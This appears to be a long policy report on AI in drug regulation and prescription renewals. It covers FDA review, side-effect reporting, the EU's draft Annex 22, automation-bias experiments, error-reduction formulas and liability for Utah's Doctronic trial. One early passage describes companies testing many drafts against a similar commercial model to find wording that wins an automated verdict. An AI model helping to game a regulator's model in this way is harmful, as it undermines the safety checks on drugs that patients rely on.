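Robert Califf, who ran the FDA under two earlier presidents, told NOTUS that AI could take over tedious tasks so that reviewers could spend more time talking to companies and looking for fabricated data. Even the drug industry's main lobby group, whose members would benefit from faster approvals, told NOTUS that it wanted human oversight.

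One argument for full automation is that software can apply one standard to every company, while two human review teams can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. But a language model may give different answers to the same question, or change its answer when someone rewords the evidence. If a model had been deciding applications when the FDA switched from Claude to Gemini, a drug that failed before the switch might have passed after it just because the agency had changed suppliers.

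A predictable model would also be easier for companies to manipulate. A company can't test repeated drafts of its application on the FDA's reviewers, but if it knew that the agency used a commercial model, it could run hundreds of drafts through a similar model and submit the wording that got the most favourable verdict. Hogan Lovells already advises companies to check how "AI-ready" their applications are. Its advice is harmless, since it recommends consistent terms and conclusions that reviewers can trace back to the data. If a model made the decision, companies would have a strong incentive to tailor their wording to the model as well.

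### One side-effect report, step by step

Companies receive many more side-effect reports than the FDA receives applications for new drugs, and much of the work is routine. Consider an invented email to the maker of a new diabetes tablet whose label mentions stomach pain but not pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas that can kill:

*My husband started your tablets in March. Last week he had terrible stomach pain and they kept him in for two nights. They said his pancreas was inflamed. Should he keep taking them?*

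Someone first has to recognise that this question is also a safety report. A usable report needs an identifiable patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug and a harmful event, and this email has all four. A language model should be good at this step because it can recognise a hospital stay in "they kept him in for two nights", which a search for the word "hospital" would miss.

The next step is coding, in which staff translate the wife's words into terms from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary. The right term here is "pancreatitis". If software picks "abdominal pain" because the email mentions stomach pain first, the mistake will affect the next step too.

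Staff then decide whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. It was serious because the patient stayed in hospital, and unexpected because pancreatitis isn't on the label, so the 15-day deadline applies. If the event were miscoded as stomach pain, which is on the label, the case could wait months for the periodic report.

Judging causality means deciding whether the tablets caused the pancreatitis. Gallstones and heavy drinking can also cause it, and the email mentions neither. A model could draft questions for the man's doctor about these causes, the date he stopped the tablets and whether he recovered afterwards. A physician would then weigh the answers. The company can't wait for them before submitting the report, because the deadline applies whatever the cause.

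Finally, the company sends the report to the FDA electronically. Ordinary software can fill in the form, check for missing fields and track the deadline, so this step doesn't need a language model.

| Step | Could software do it alone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a report | Only for messages that mention no health problem, with sample checks | If it dismisses a real report, nobody may read the message again |
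| Coding | For common terms, with sample checks | A wrong term can make a new side effect look familiar |
| Seriousness and expectedness | It could raise a case's priority but not lower it | An unnecessary urgent report costs some time, while a missed one can cost lives |
| Causality | No | The important facts are often missing, and weighing them takes medical judgement |
| Submission | Yes | The rules are fixed, and other software can confirm that the report arrived |

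If companies follow the rule for seriousness and let software classify every doubtful case as serious, the FDA will receive more urgent reports about trivial events, and important reports will be harder to find. Companies would have to measure how many extra reports the software produces.

### What a missed report costs

A missed report mainly harms later patients, because the company and the FDA take longer to notice the danger. It rarely harms the patient it describes, who has usually seen a doctor already.

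Suppose, with invented figures, that 500,000 people take the diabetes tablet and it causes pancreatitis in one in 10,000 of them each year, or 50 people. Only one case in ten is reported, so the company receives five reports a year. It investigates after the third, which arrives after about seven months on average. If software misses one report in five, the company registers only four a year, and the third comes after nine months on average. Seven or eight more people develop pancreatitis during the delay.

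The delay is longer if the software always misses the same kind of report. If three in five reports are emails that describe symptoms without naming a disease, and the software overlooks all of them, the company receives only two usable reports a year. The third usable report arrives after 18 months, and the delay leads to about 45 additional cases. A random check of all messages would probably catch this error sooner than a check of only the messages the software had marked as safety reports.

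Human staff miss reports too, and a fair comparison would need their error rate. Automation could also speed up the later stages. According to RAPS, Walsh told the June 2025 conference that AI might produce safety studies from Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring products on the market, in real time instead of in three to four weeks. In the invented example, acting three weeks earlier would prevent about three cases, but missing one report in five would lead to more than twice that many additional cases.

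The risks increase if companies and the FDA both automate. Suppose a company's model summarises the wife's follow-up email but omits that her husband's pain stopped when he stopped the tablets and came back when he restarted them. This is strong evidence that the drug caused the pain. Elsa then summarises this summary, along with 300 others, and can't restore the missing fact. Each organisation may assume that someone at the other has read the original email.

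### Europe's draft rule for factories

European regulators have proposed a much stricter rule for manufacturing. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which inspectors from many countries coordinate their work, published a draft of Annex 22. The annex would add a part about AI to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards that factories must follow when they make medicines.

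The draft covers "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under PIC/S's text, companies should not use generative AI or language models for critical work. They may use them for non-critical tasks if qualified people are responsible for checking the output. The rule would also affect manufacturers outside Europe, because they must meet EU standards to export to the EU (PharmTech, 2026).

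Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The draft had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency had said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year.

Regulators may drop the exclusion of language models. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* (2026) reports that many commenters wanted regulators to judge each use by its risks instead of banning a technology. The EMA was reconsidering its position and scheduled a workshop on the question for 30 June and 1 July, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

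Critics are right that a model that always gives the same output isn't necessarily accurate, as GPT-5.6-terra's consistent mistakes about painkillers showed. But regulators have a practical reason to want fixed outputs. An inspector can check a company's recorded test result by repeating the test only if the model gives the same output every time.

The draft also includes a requirement that would be useful for prescriptions. Before a company replaces an existing process with a model, it must set a target for the model at least as high as the old process's performance. To do this, it has to measure how well people do the job now, and that figure is missing from the dispute over Doctronic.

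The draft also sets requirements for human review. A company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person will make the final decision needs more than that person's signature. It must train her and monitor how consistently she performs, and it may have to have her check every output.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online that shows why checking each AI output individually may not be enough. A client used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from a factory's normal process. Quality staff approved each rating. When Bhandari's team compared several months of ratings, they found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low risk. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a deviation didn't include words such as "sterile", the tool rated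 it low or medium, and some of those deviations should have been rated high.

Bhandari advises companies on such problems for a living, and he doesn't name the client or say how many ratings were wrong. But the flaw he describes is easy to believe, and nobody could have seen it in a single rating. Comparing the results from different sites helped, while removing the reviewers or telling them to read each case more carefully wouldn't have solved the problem.

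### Guidance for companies' own models

US manufacturing rules don't specifically mention AI. In *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that "regulatory silence is not a prohibition", and that a company must justify and control an AI tool like any other part of production.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) gives more specific advice about models whose output supports a decision on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance is still a draft, and it would not be legally binding even in its final form.

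The guidance sets out seven steps. A company defines the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the model, then assesses the risk. It plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, records the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that use. According to a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), credibility means trust, based on evidence, in the model's performance for a particular use.

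The risk of using a model depends on its influence, meaning how much its output counts compared with other evidence, and on the harm a wrong decision could do. A model that sorts side-effect reports into serious and non-serious has little influence if staff also read every report. It has much more if nobody else reads the reports it marks non-serious, although the possible harm is the same. A company that removes the reviewer should therefore need stronger evidence that the model works.

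This guidance is for companies, but the FDA could apply the same test to Elsa. For a summary of trial deaths, for example, it could ask how much the reviewer relies on the summary and what would happen if a death were missing. In 2025 Hogan Lovells complained that it was unclear how the agency defined success for Elsa, according to PharmExec. The FDA expects companies to prove that their models are credible, so it should be willing to publish similar evidence about its own.

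On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the EMA issued ten joint principles for using AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). They cover human-centred design, risk, technical standards, a clear context of use, expertise from several fields, data management, model design, performance testing, monitoring over time and clear information for users. The Polish legal news site Infor.pl says they aren't binding and interprets the first three as partly intended to keep AI under human control (*10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*). The principles are too general to show a company which side-effect reports a person must read.

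Existing law gives companies a reason to check model-generated data before sending it to the FDA. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) that submitting false data that a model generated and nobody verified may count as a material misrepresentation, even if the company didn't mean to deceive anyone. The firm describes review by a qualified person as the legal backstop for AI-generated evidence.

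### How regulatory errors differ from prescribing errors

If a renewal system sends a woman the wrong dose of lisinopril, she may feel dizzy within days and call her doctor. If the FDA approves a label with the wrong dose for patients with weak kidneys, the harm spreads across thousands of patients. Each doctor might see one or two of them and blame their kidney disease. It could take years before someone compares enough cases to suspect the label.

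Mistakes in regulation often take longer to reach patients. A reviewer who finds a false figure in Elsa's summary three months into a review can correct it before it harms anyone. Drafting and summarising are therefore relatively safe to automate, as long as people still check the work before the decision. Once the FDA has approved a drug, it can change the label or withdraw its approval, but it can't undo any harm to patients who have already taken the drug.

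Automation is also much harder to test on approvals than on renewals or side-effect reports, because there are so few approvals. The FDA approves roughly 50 entirely new drugs in a typical year. If a model assessed all of them for ten years alongside human reviewers and made no serious mistakes in 500 decisions, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent by the rule of three. That would be about one serious mistake every three years, and each could affect millions of people.

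Testing a model on old drug applications would be quicker than testing it on new ones, but less convincing. For example, the maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A model that rejects Vioxx may only be repeating information from later articles. The FDA could hide the drug's name, but the model might still identify it from the trial results. Side-effect reports are easier to test on, because a large company could have experts grade thousands of new ones within months.

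Mistakes in regulation can also undermine the checks at later stages, because pharmacists and language models both rely on the label. If the label gives the wrong dose, a system like Doctronic's could follow it perfectly and still harm the patient. A doctor who has treated many people with weak kidneys might question a dose that looked too high. If software has replaced the doctor as well, the mistake may continue until enough patients are harmed for someone to notice the pattern.

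## Over-trust, and whether a human reviewer catches errors

Utah's trials, the FDA's use of Elsa and Europe's draft rule for factories all rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. A reviewer can miss a mistake because she is rushed or careless, or because she over-trusts the model, meaning she relies on it more than its accuracy warrants. One form of over-trust is automation bias, the tendency of a person checking a machine to accept its wrong outputs or to miss what it missed. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

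A doctor over-trusts a model if she signs a renewal of lisinopril without looking for the potassium result. A patient over-trusts one if he injects a double dose of insulin because a chatbot suggested it. An institution can over-trust the model or the reviewer. A hospital that tests a model lightly because a doctor has to approve every output is assuming that she will catch nearly all the mistakes. Utah's officials relied on a similar assumption when they reassured the medical board that a doctor approved every renewal. The institution's mistake can make the doctor's more likely, since the institution decides how many renewals she has to check in an hour.

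### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

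NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that doctors given sound ChatGPT recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases and the second in 76.1 percent. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors in each group used it.

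These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the doctors with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. But both groups had ChatGPT and the training, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none or whether the training helped.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Wrong advice significantly reduced their accuracy. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which must refer to the odds unless the professionals were right no more than a tenth of the time without it.

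*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the experiment that found the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

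Both experiments contained far more errors than a working clinic would tolerate, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. A doctor who notices one bad recommendation has a reason to doubt the next, but in a real service she might see 200 sound renewals in a row and stop checking for errors.

*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models and infectious diseases, cites a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of all cases led to unnecessary drugs to control the heartbeat or prevent clots. The clinicians did much better than the radiologists, but the mistakes they missed still exposed patients to drugs that can cause serious bleeding.

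### Pharmacists who checked pills

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested 30 US pharmacists on a task easier than reading a mammogram. Each pharmacist compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference image of the prescribed drug, and had to accept or reject the bottle. They did this 100 times alone and 100 times with help from image-recognition software, which is not a language model.

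Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The others also saw a chart of the probabilities the software assigned to its answers. The software is normally right about 98.5 percent of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79 percent so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes. Of every 100 bottles, 24 held the wrong pills, and the software approved two of these. It also rejected 16 correctly filled bottles.

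The table gives the percentage of decisions that the pharmacists got right.

| Bottle and advice | No software | Simple display | Display with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, software rejects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, software approves | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct pills, software approves | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct pills, software rejects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
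| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

(Without software there is one figure for all wrong pills and one for all correct pills, so each appears twice.)

With the simple display, wrong approvals lowered the pharmacists' success rate from 81.2 to 76.7 percent, a small drop compared with the radiologists'. The pharmacists could see the evidence and usually needed less than ten seconds to compare the pictures. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people generally defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check independently. Among the pharmacists, false alarms did more damage than wrong approvals, leading them to reject almost one in five correct bottles.

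The figures for wrong approvals rest on only 30 decisions for each display, because 15 pharmacists each checked two such bottles. The gap between 76.7 and 83.3 percent is therefore only two decisions. The pharmacists also saw different pictures when they worked alone, and the pills the software got wrong may have been harder to tell apart.

Wrong approvals would be much rarer in a working pharmacy. Lester and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.5 percent of prescriptions contain a dispensing error. If the software missed 1.5 percent of those errors, it would approve the wrong pills about once in 4,400 prescriptions. An average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so one wrong approval would occur there every three or four weeks. Reviewers would find it difficult to stay alert for such rare mistakes, because vigilance declines during long, repetitive tasks.

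Reviewing a renewal involves both kinds of work. A doctor can compare a dose with the label almost as easily as a pharmacist compares two pictures. Deciding whether a patient's new rash comes from her tablets is closer to reading a mammogram. Advice can make reviewers less accurate even on the easier part. In the Singapore study of prescribing errors, pharmacists caught fewer wrong doses with a language model's help than without it. *Black Box Warning* also cites a study in which mistaken alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

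### When review reduces errors

A reviewer helps by catching wrong outputs and does harm by spoiling correct ones. Let p be the model's error rate, d the share of its errors that she catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Then:

error rate after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

This is lower than p only if:

p × d > (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model gets 2 percent of prescription renewals wrong, and a doctor reviewing them catches half of the errors but wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct renewals. In 10,000 renewals, the model makes 200 errors. The doctor corrects 100 of them but introduces 98 new ones, which leaves 198, an error rate of 1.98 percent. At twelve seconds per renewal, her review takes about 33 hours and reduces the total by two errors.

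If a better model halves the error rate to 1 percent, the same doctor adds more errors than she removes. She catches 50 of the 100 errors but spoils 99 correct renewals, which raises the total to 149. She reviews as well as before, but there are now fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct renewals to spoil.

The pharmacists' results can supply realistic values of d and f for bottles that the software has approved. Suppose it approves 10,000 bottles and 200 of them hold the wrong pills:

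| | Simple display | Display with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bottles caught | 153 | 167 |
| Wrong bottles missed | 47 | 33 |
| Correct bottles rejected | 78 | 578 |
| Total mistakes after review | 125 | 611 |

According to the formula, review with the simple display reduces mistakes from 200 to 125, while review with the probabilities triples them. The display with probabilities may still be safer for patients, because fewer of them get the wrong pills. In most of its extra mistakes, the bottle is correct and somebody has to look at it again.

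The formula should therefore include the harm from each kind of mistake. If a missed error does harm H and a spoiled output does harm S, review prevents more harm than it causes when p × d × H is greater than (1 − p) × f × S. If the doctor can only send a renewal back with a question, S is a short delay. If she changes a correct dose to a wrong one, S may be as large as H, and the simple formula applies. A clinic could therefore let reviewers refuse a renewal on their own but require a second check before they change a dose.

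The value of d also varies with the kind of error. A doctor might catch 90 percent of wrong doses. But if she sees only what the system recorded, she will catch almost none of the renewals that are wrong because the system never asked whether the patient's lips had swelled. If the two kinds of error are equally common, d is about 45 percent, and reading more carefully can raise it only a little. To catch more, she needs to see the patient's record or talk to the patient.

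### Patients as the last check

When a chatbot answers a patient directly, the patient is the only reviewer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well ordinary people do this. Models named the relevant conditions far less often in conversations with members of the British public than on written scenarios. People in a control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model.

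The transcripts help explain why. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, but participants left about half of those suggestions out of their final answers. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, so they did barely better than picking at random from the model's suggestions.

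The participants also dropped good advice, so this is different from over-trust. In the formula's terms, they had a low d and a high f. Some did judge the model by its manner. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the model's answer, which is a sensible way to check advice one can't judge directly.

Two other participants sent the model nearly the same description of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. A doctor might have recognised the second answer as wrong, but a patient who gets only that answer has little reason to question it.

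The models date from 2024. The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were ill, and someone with a real and frightening headache might ask more questions, or might be too distressed to ask any. The scenarios also concerned diagnosis and where to seek help. Patients might do better with a question such as whether to take ibuprofen with lisinopril, because they would have less to describe and fewer suggestions to choose from.

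### Does weak review justify removing the reviewer?

Advocates of automation can argue from these experiments that if doctors accept many of a machine's mistakes, the check is a formality that delays treatment and costs money. Another trial suggests that doctors also make poor use of a good model's answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76 percent for doctors who could use a language model and 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

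But these doctors had to decide what to ask the model and how to use its replies, rather than review finished answers. The model also had an advantage it would lack in a renewal service, because someone had already collected and written down the relevant facts.

Removing reviewers, even poor ones, reduces d to zero. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists still rated about one mammogram in five correctly, and the pharmacists caught at least three-quarters of the wrong pills that the software approved. Whether a weak check is worth keeping depends on how much harm a missed error does. In the invented example for apixaban, the expected harm of approving a renewal was five times the harm caused by a review, so a doctor who catches only one error in five prevents as much harm as her reviews cause. In the example for atorvastatin, her reviews would do more harm than good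 even if she caught every error. The advocates' conclusion is right for atorvastatin because errors there do little harm, and it would be right even if doctors never over-trusted anything.

Opponents argue instead that if trained doctors believe a model when it is wrong, patients and pharmacists will trust it even more once no doctor is involved. Bean and colleagues' results show that patients are poor judges of a model's advice, but neither their study nor the other experiments compared patients' trust in supervised and unsupervised models.

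Pharmacists may check a prescription renewal more carefully when they know that no doctor has seen it. A doctor's signature may lead them to assume that the doctor examined the case, but Utah's system tells them when AI produced a renewal. Researchers could test this by giving pharmacists identical faulty renewals, labelling some as approved by a doctor and others as produced by AI alone, and counting how many of each they question.

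The opponents' other conclusion, that institutions should redesign the human review, has better support. In these experiments, the share of cases that people got right despite wrong advice ranged from about 20 to 86 percent. Much of that range probably reflects how hard the tasks were. A clinic can't always make a task easier, but it can change who does the review, what reviewers see and how long they have.

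### Losing the skill to review

In the mammogram experiment, the accuracy of the least and most experienced radiologists was within three points when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. A hospital whose reviewers were losing their skill might therefore see no change in its results until the model made a mistake.

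A doctor who has handled prescription renewals herself for ten years draws on that experience when she reviews a model's renewals. A doctor who starts her career as a reviewer may never gain that experience, because she would rarely have to work out which questions to ask a patient on lisinopril. She might therefore not notice when the model fails to ask one.

The radiologists' results only compare different people, so they don't prove that anyone loses skill by using AI. An experiment that Lester and colleagues cite tested more directly how AI help affects learning. Some people received a recommendation and an explanation before they decided, some received both after they decided, and some received only an explanation. All three kinds of help improved people's decisions, but only those who received just the explanation, and so had to reach their own conclusion, also learned from the task.

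A clinic could keep its doctors in practice at little expense by giving each of them a share of the renewals, perhaps one in ten, without the model's answer. This would also show how often doctors make mistakes on their own, a figure missing from the dispute over Doctronic. But a few dozen unassisted cases a month may not be enough to maintain a skill, and are even less likely to be enough to teach it to a new doctor.

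### Ways to improve review

A clinic can warn reviewers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this on 72 doctors trained in using AI. As in the trial in Pakistan, they assessed six cases and could consult recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. This time the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

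Because the doctors got the general figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which of them helped. The test was also easy for the traffic light, because the researchers had put the errors into ChatGPT's answers and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. If all the models had learned the same outdated advice about a drug, the light would be green and could make a doctor more trusting. An advocate of automation might propose that software escalate every case that isn't green, without showing doctors the light. That would be a reasonable design, but a doctor would still have to decide the escalated cases.

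Lester and colleagues report that pharmacists in the pill experiment trusted the software more when it displayed its uncertainty as probabilities, but also rejected more bottles that it had correctly approved. A display that makes people cautious is useful if a second look is quick, as it is with pills, but would be less useful in a renewal service where every doubt means another appointment.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Showing the source may work better for facts such as doses but, as with Elsa's citations, it won't reveal what the model left out.

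Another approach is to have the reviewer decide before she sees the model's answer, so that it can't influence her. Studies have had mixed results. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came after their own judgement. In another it cites, veterinary radiologists did better when the advice came first. When it came afterwards, they rarely changed their minds, even if the advice was good.

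Kim and colleagues then tested the timing of the software's advice on 50 pharmacists, using the same pill-checking task. The advice was either visible from the start or interrupted the pharmacist only if it contradicted their decision. After each bottle, the pharmacists rated their trust in the software from 0 to 100. Correct advice changed the rating by about 3 points on average, and incorrect advice changed it by about 16. The interruptions produced the largest changes.

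This could be a problem for medication alerts, since a few false alarms may leave a reviewer with too little trust in a real one. But the study measured trust, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the pharmacists went on to ignore good advice. It also reports how trust changed after each kind of mistake, but that comparison is unreliable because the number of decisions in each category doesn't match the study's stated design.

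Deciding first also takes more time, because the reviewer has to do the whole job herself. For routine renewals, this would remove most of the benefit of having a model. A clinic could find the time for a small random sample, or for drugs such as apixaban.

Giving reviewers fewer, harder cases might help more. The doctor who spends 33 hours on 10,000 renewals catches 100 of the 200 errors and spoils 98 correct renewals. If software picked out the 1,000 most doubtful renewals, and these contained 150 of the errors, she could spend two minutes on each in the same 33 hours. If she then caught 80 percent of the errors she saw, she would catch 120, and at the same rate as before she would spoil about 9 correct renewals. The number of errors left would fall from 198 to 89. She would also find an error in about one case in eight, which would give her a reason to stay alert.

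This depends on how many of the errors the sorting puts in the doubtful pile. If that pile contained only 100 of the 200 errors, she would catch 80, fewer than when she rushed through everything. No doctor would see the errors in the other pile (50 in the first example) unless the clinic also checked a random sample of it.

Finally, a clinic can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as in these experiments. It would add faulty renewals to a doctor's queue, block them from reaching a pharmacy, and count how many she catches. Thirty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If she catches 23 of them, her true rate could be from about 58 to 90 percent. With 300 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to about 72 to 81 percent. The clinic should also count the correct renewals she refuses, because a doctor could catch every planted error by refusing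 every renewal.

A test with planted errors can distinguish a careful doctor from one who approves everything, which an agreement rate can't do. The test should include the errors that are hardest to see. A tenfold overdose of lisinopril is easy to plant but also easy to catch. A better test would be a lisinopril renewal with the right dose, a patient who says she feels well, and a high potassium result that the doctor will find only if she opens the laboratory record.

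## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose a hospital test in July shows that a woman's kidneys are failing and her potassium is rising, but nobody reads the result, so she isn't told. In September she renews her lisinopril for 90 days at her usual dose. A doctor who had seen the result would probably have reduced the dose or stopped the drug, and repeated the test. In October her potassium rises so high that her heart stops beating normally. She survives, but spends nine days in hospital and can't work for three months.

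She may want someone to explain why she got the tablets. She needs money for the hospital bill and her lost wages. She may think whoever made the mistake should face discipline, such as losing a licence, and she may want the process corrected before it harms the next patient. Different institutions provide these four forms of accountability, and a patient can get one without the others.

### When a doctor renews the prescription

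If a doctor renews the prescription, the line of responsibility is short. Jaiswal and colleagues describe it in their August 2026 JAMA Internal Medicine article as a named clinician, a licence, a medical board and a malpractice insurer, according to Nonalgorithmic.

The patient can ask the doctor what happened, and in a lawsuit her lawyer can question the doctor under oath. To get compensation, she must show that the doctor was less careful than a competent doctor would have been, and that this caused the injury. If she succeeds, the insurer pays. The medical board can restrict or withdraw the doctor's licence, though it is unlikely to do so over one missed result. The doctor will probably check the laboratory record next time, but other doctors who skip it will carry on as before.

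The patient could easily lose her case. Courts judge a doctor largely by what other competent doctors do, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended Doctronic by pointing out that busy doctors may approve renewals without looking closely at recent tests. A doctor who had done the same could defend herself with that argument.

### When an autonomous system renews it

Now suppose that Doctronic's system renewed the tablets in the trial's third phase, when doctors check only 5 to 10 percent of renewals, and that hers was not among them. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties in this chain: the developer, a contracted doctor who had checked some earlier renewals, the state office, the pharmacy, and the patient herself, who accepted the company's terms. Each of them contributed to the injury and has a defence.

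| Party | What it did | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Built a system that asked about blood tests but didn't obtain the results | The state approved this procedure, and the system followed it |
| Contracted doctor | Reviewed earlier renewals, and may be the named prescriber | She never saw this request |
| State office | Allowed the trial without requiring medical records | It ran a limited test, and ordinary renewals have the same weakness |
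| Pharmacy | Dispensed the tablets | The dose was normal, and it had no access to the hospital's results |
| Patient | Said that she had had her blood tests | It was true, and nobody had told her the result |

The patient's defence is the best of the five. Doctronic's is the weakest, because the company knew that the system relied on her answer and that lisinopril can be dangerous for failing kidneys. But none of the defences is absurd, so she may have to argue with several parties, each of which can blame another.

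### What the patient can recover

In March 2026, Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the question of accountability in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Jaiswal and colleagues made a similar criticism in August, reporting that the terms denied any doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic (2024) had similar terms for its chatbot in March 2024, when it told users that using the service created no relationship with a licensed professional and that the chatbot "is often wrong".

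Doctronic's current *Terms of Service* treat renewals differently. The named prescriber is a licensed doctor from an affiliated medical practice, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". Doctronic accepts that this doctor has a doctor–patient relationship with the patient and that each renewal counts as the doctor's practice of medicine. The old disclaimers now cover only the free chatbot. The critics may have been describing earlier terms, or only the part of the current terms about the chatbot.

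This change helps the injured woman, because she now has a named doctor to sue for malpractice and a better chance of being paid. Doctronic limits its liability for the chatbot to $200 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater, but its limit for renewals is whatever its professional and technology insurance, or that of the affiliated practice, will cover.

The terms don't specify that amount, which matters most if one flaw injures many patients. Suppose, for illustration, that the insurance covers $3 million in total and one flaw causes 100 people to lose $500,000 each. Split equally, the insurance would give each person $30,000, or 6 percent of the loss. If 100 doctors had each injured one patient instead, each claim would usually have separate cover. The law may override the limit in some cases, but a bankrupt company may still be unable to pay patients what it owes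 them.

The woman must also give Doctronic 30 days to settle the dispute informally before she can bring a claim. A private arbitrator then decides most claims, although she can bring a small claim in court. She can opt out of arbitration by post, but only within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, and that deadline may have passed by the time lisinopril injures her.

In individual arbitration, patients can't combine their claims, so 100 people injured by the same software flaw would need 100 proceedings, and each would have to pay for experts to examine the same system. Arbitration is also usually private, which makes it harder for one patient to learn what another discovered.

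The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic preserves the right of injured users and third parties to seek any remedy the law allows from the company. According to the National Law Review, Utah law lets such agreements include restitution to users and civil fines. Doctronic's agreement sets no fines or fixed payments, so an injured patient has to rely on ordinary law. The state is better protected, because Doctronic promised to cover claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from the company's work.

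### Who can be disciplined

Under Utah's arrangement, patients lose the most protection in professional discipline. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its system renews prescriptions under the agreement. The division also agreed not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is being the named prescriber.

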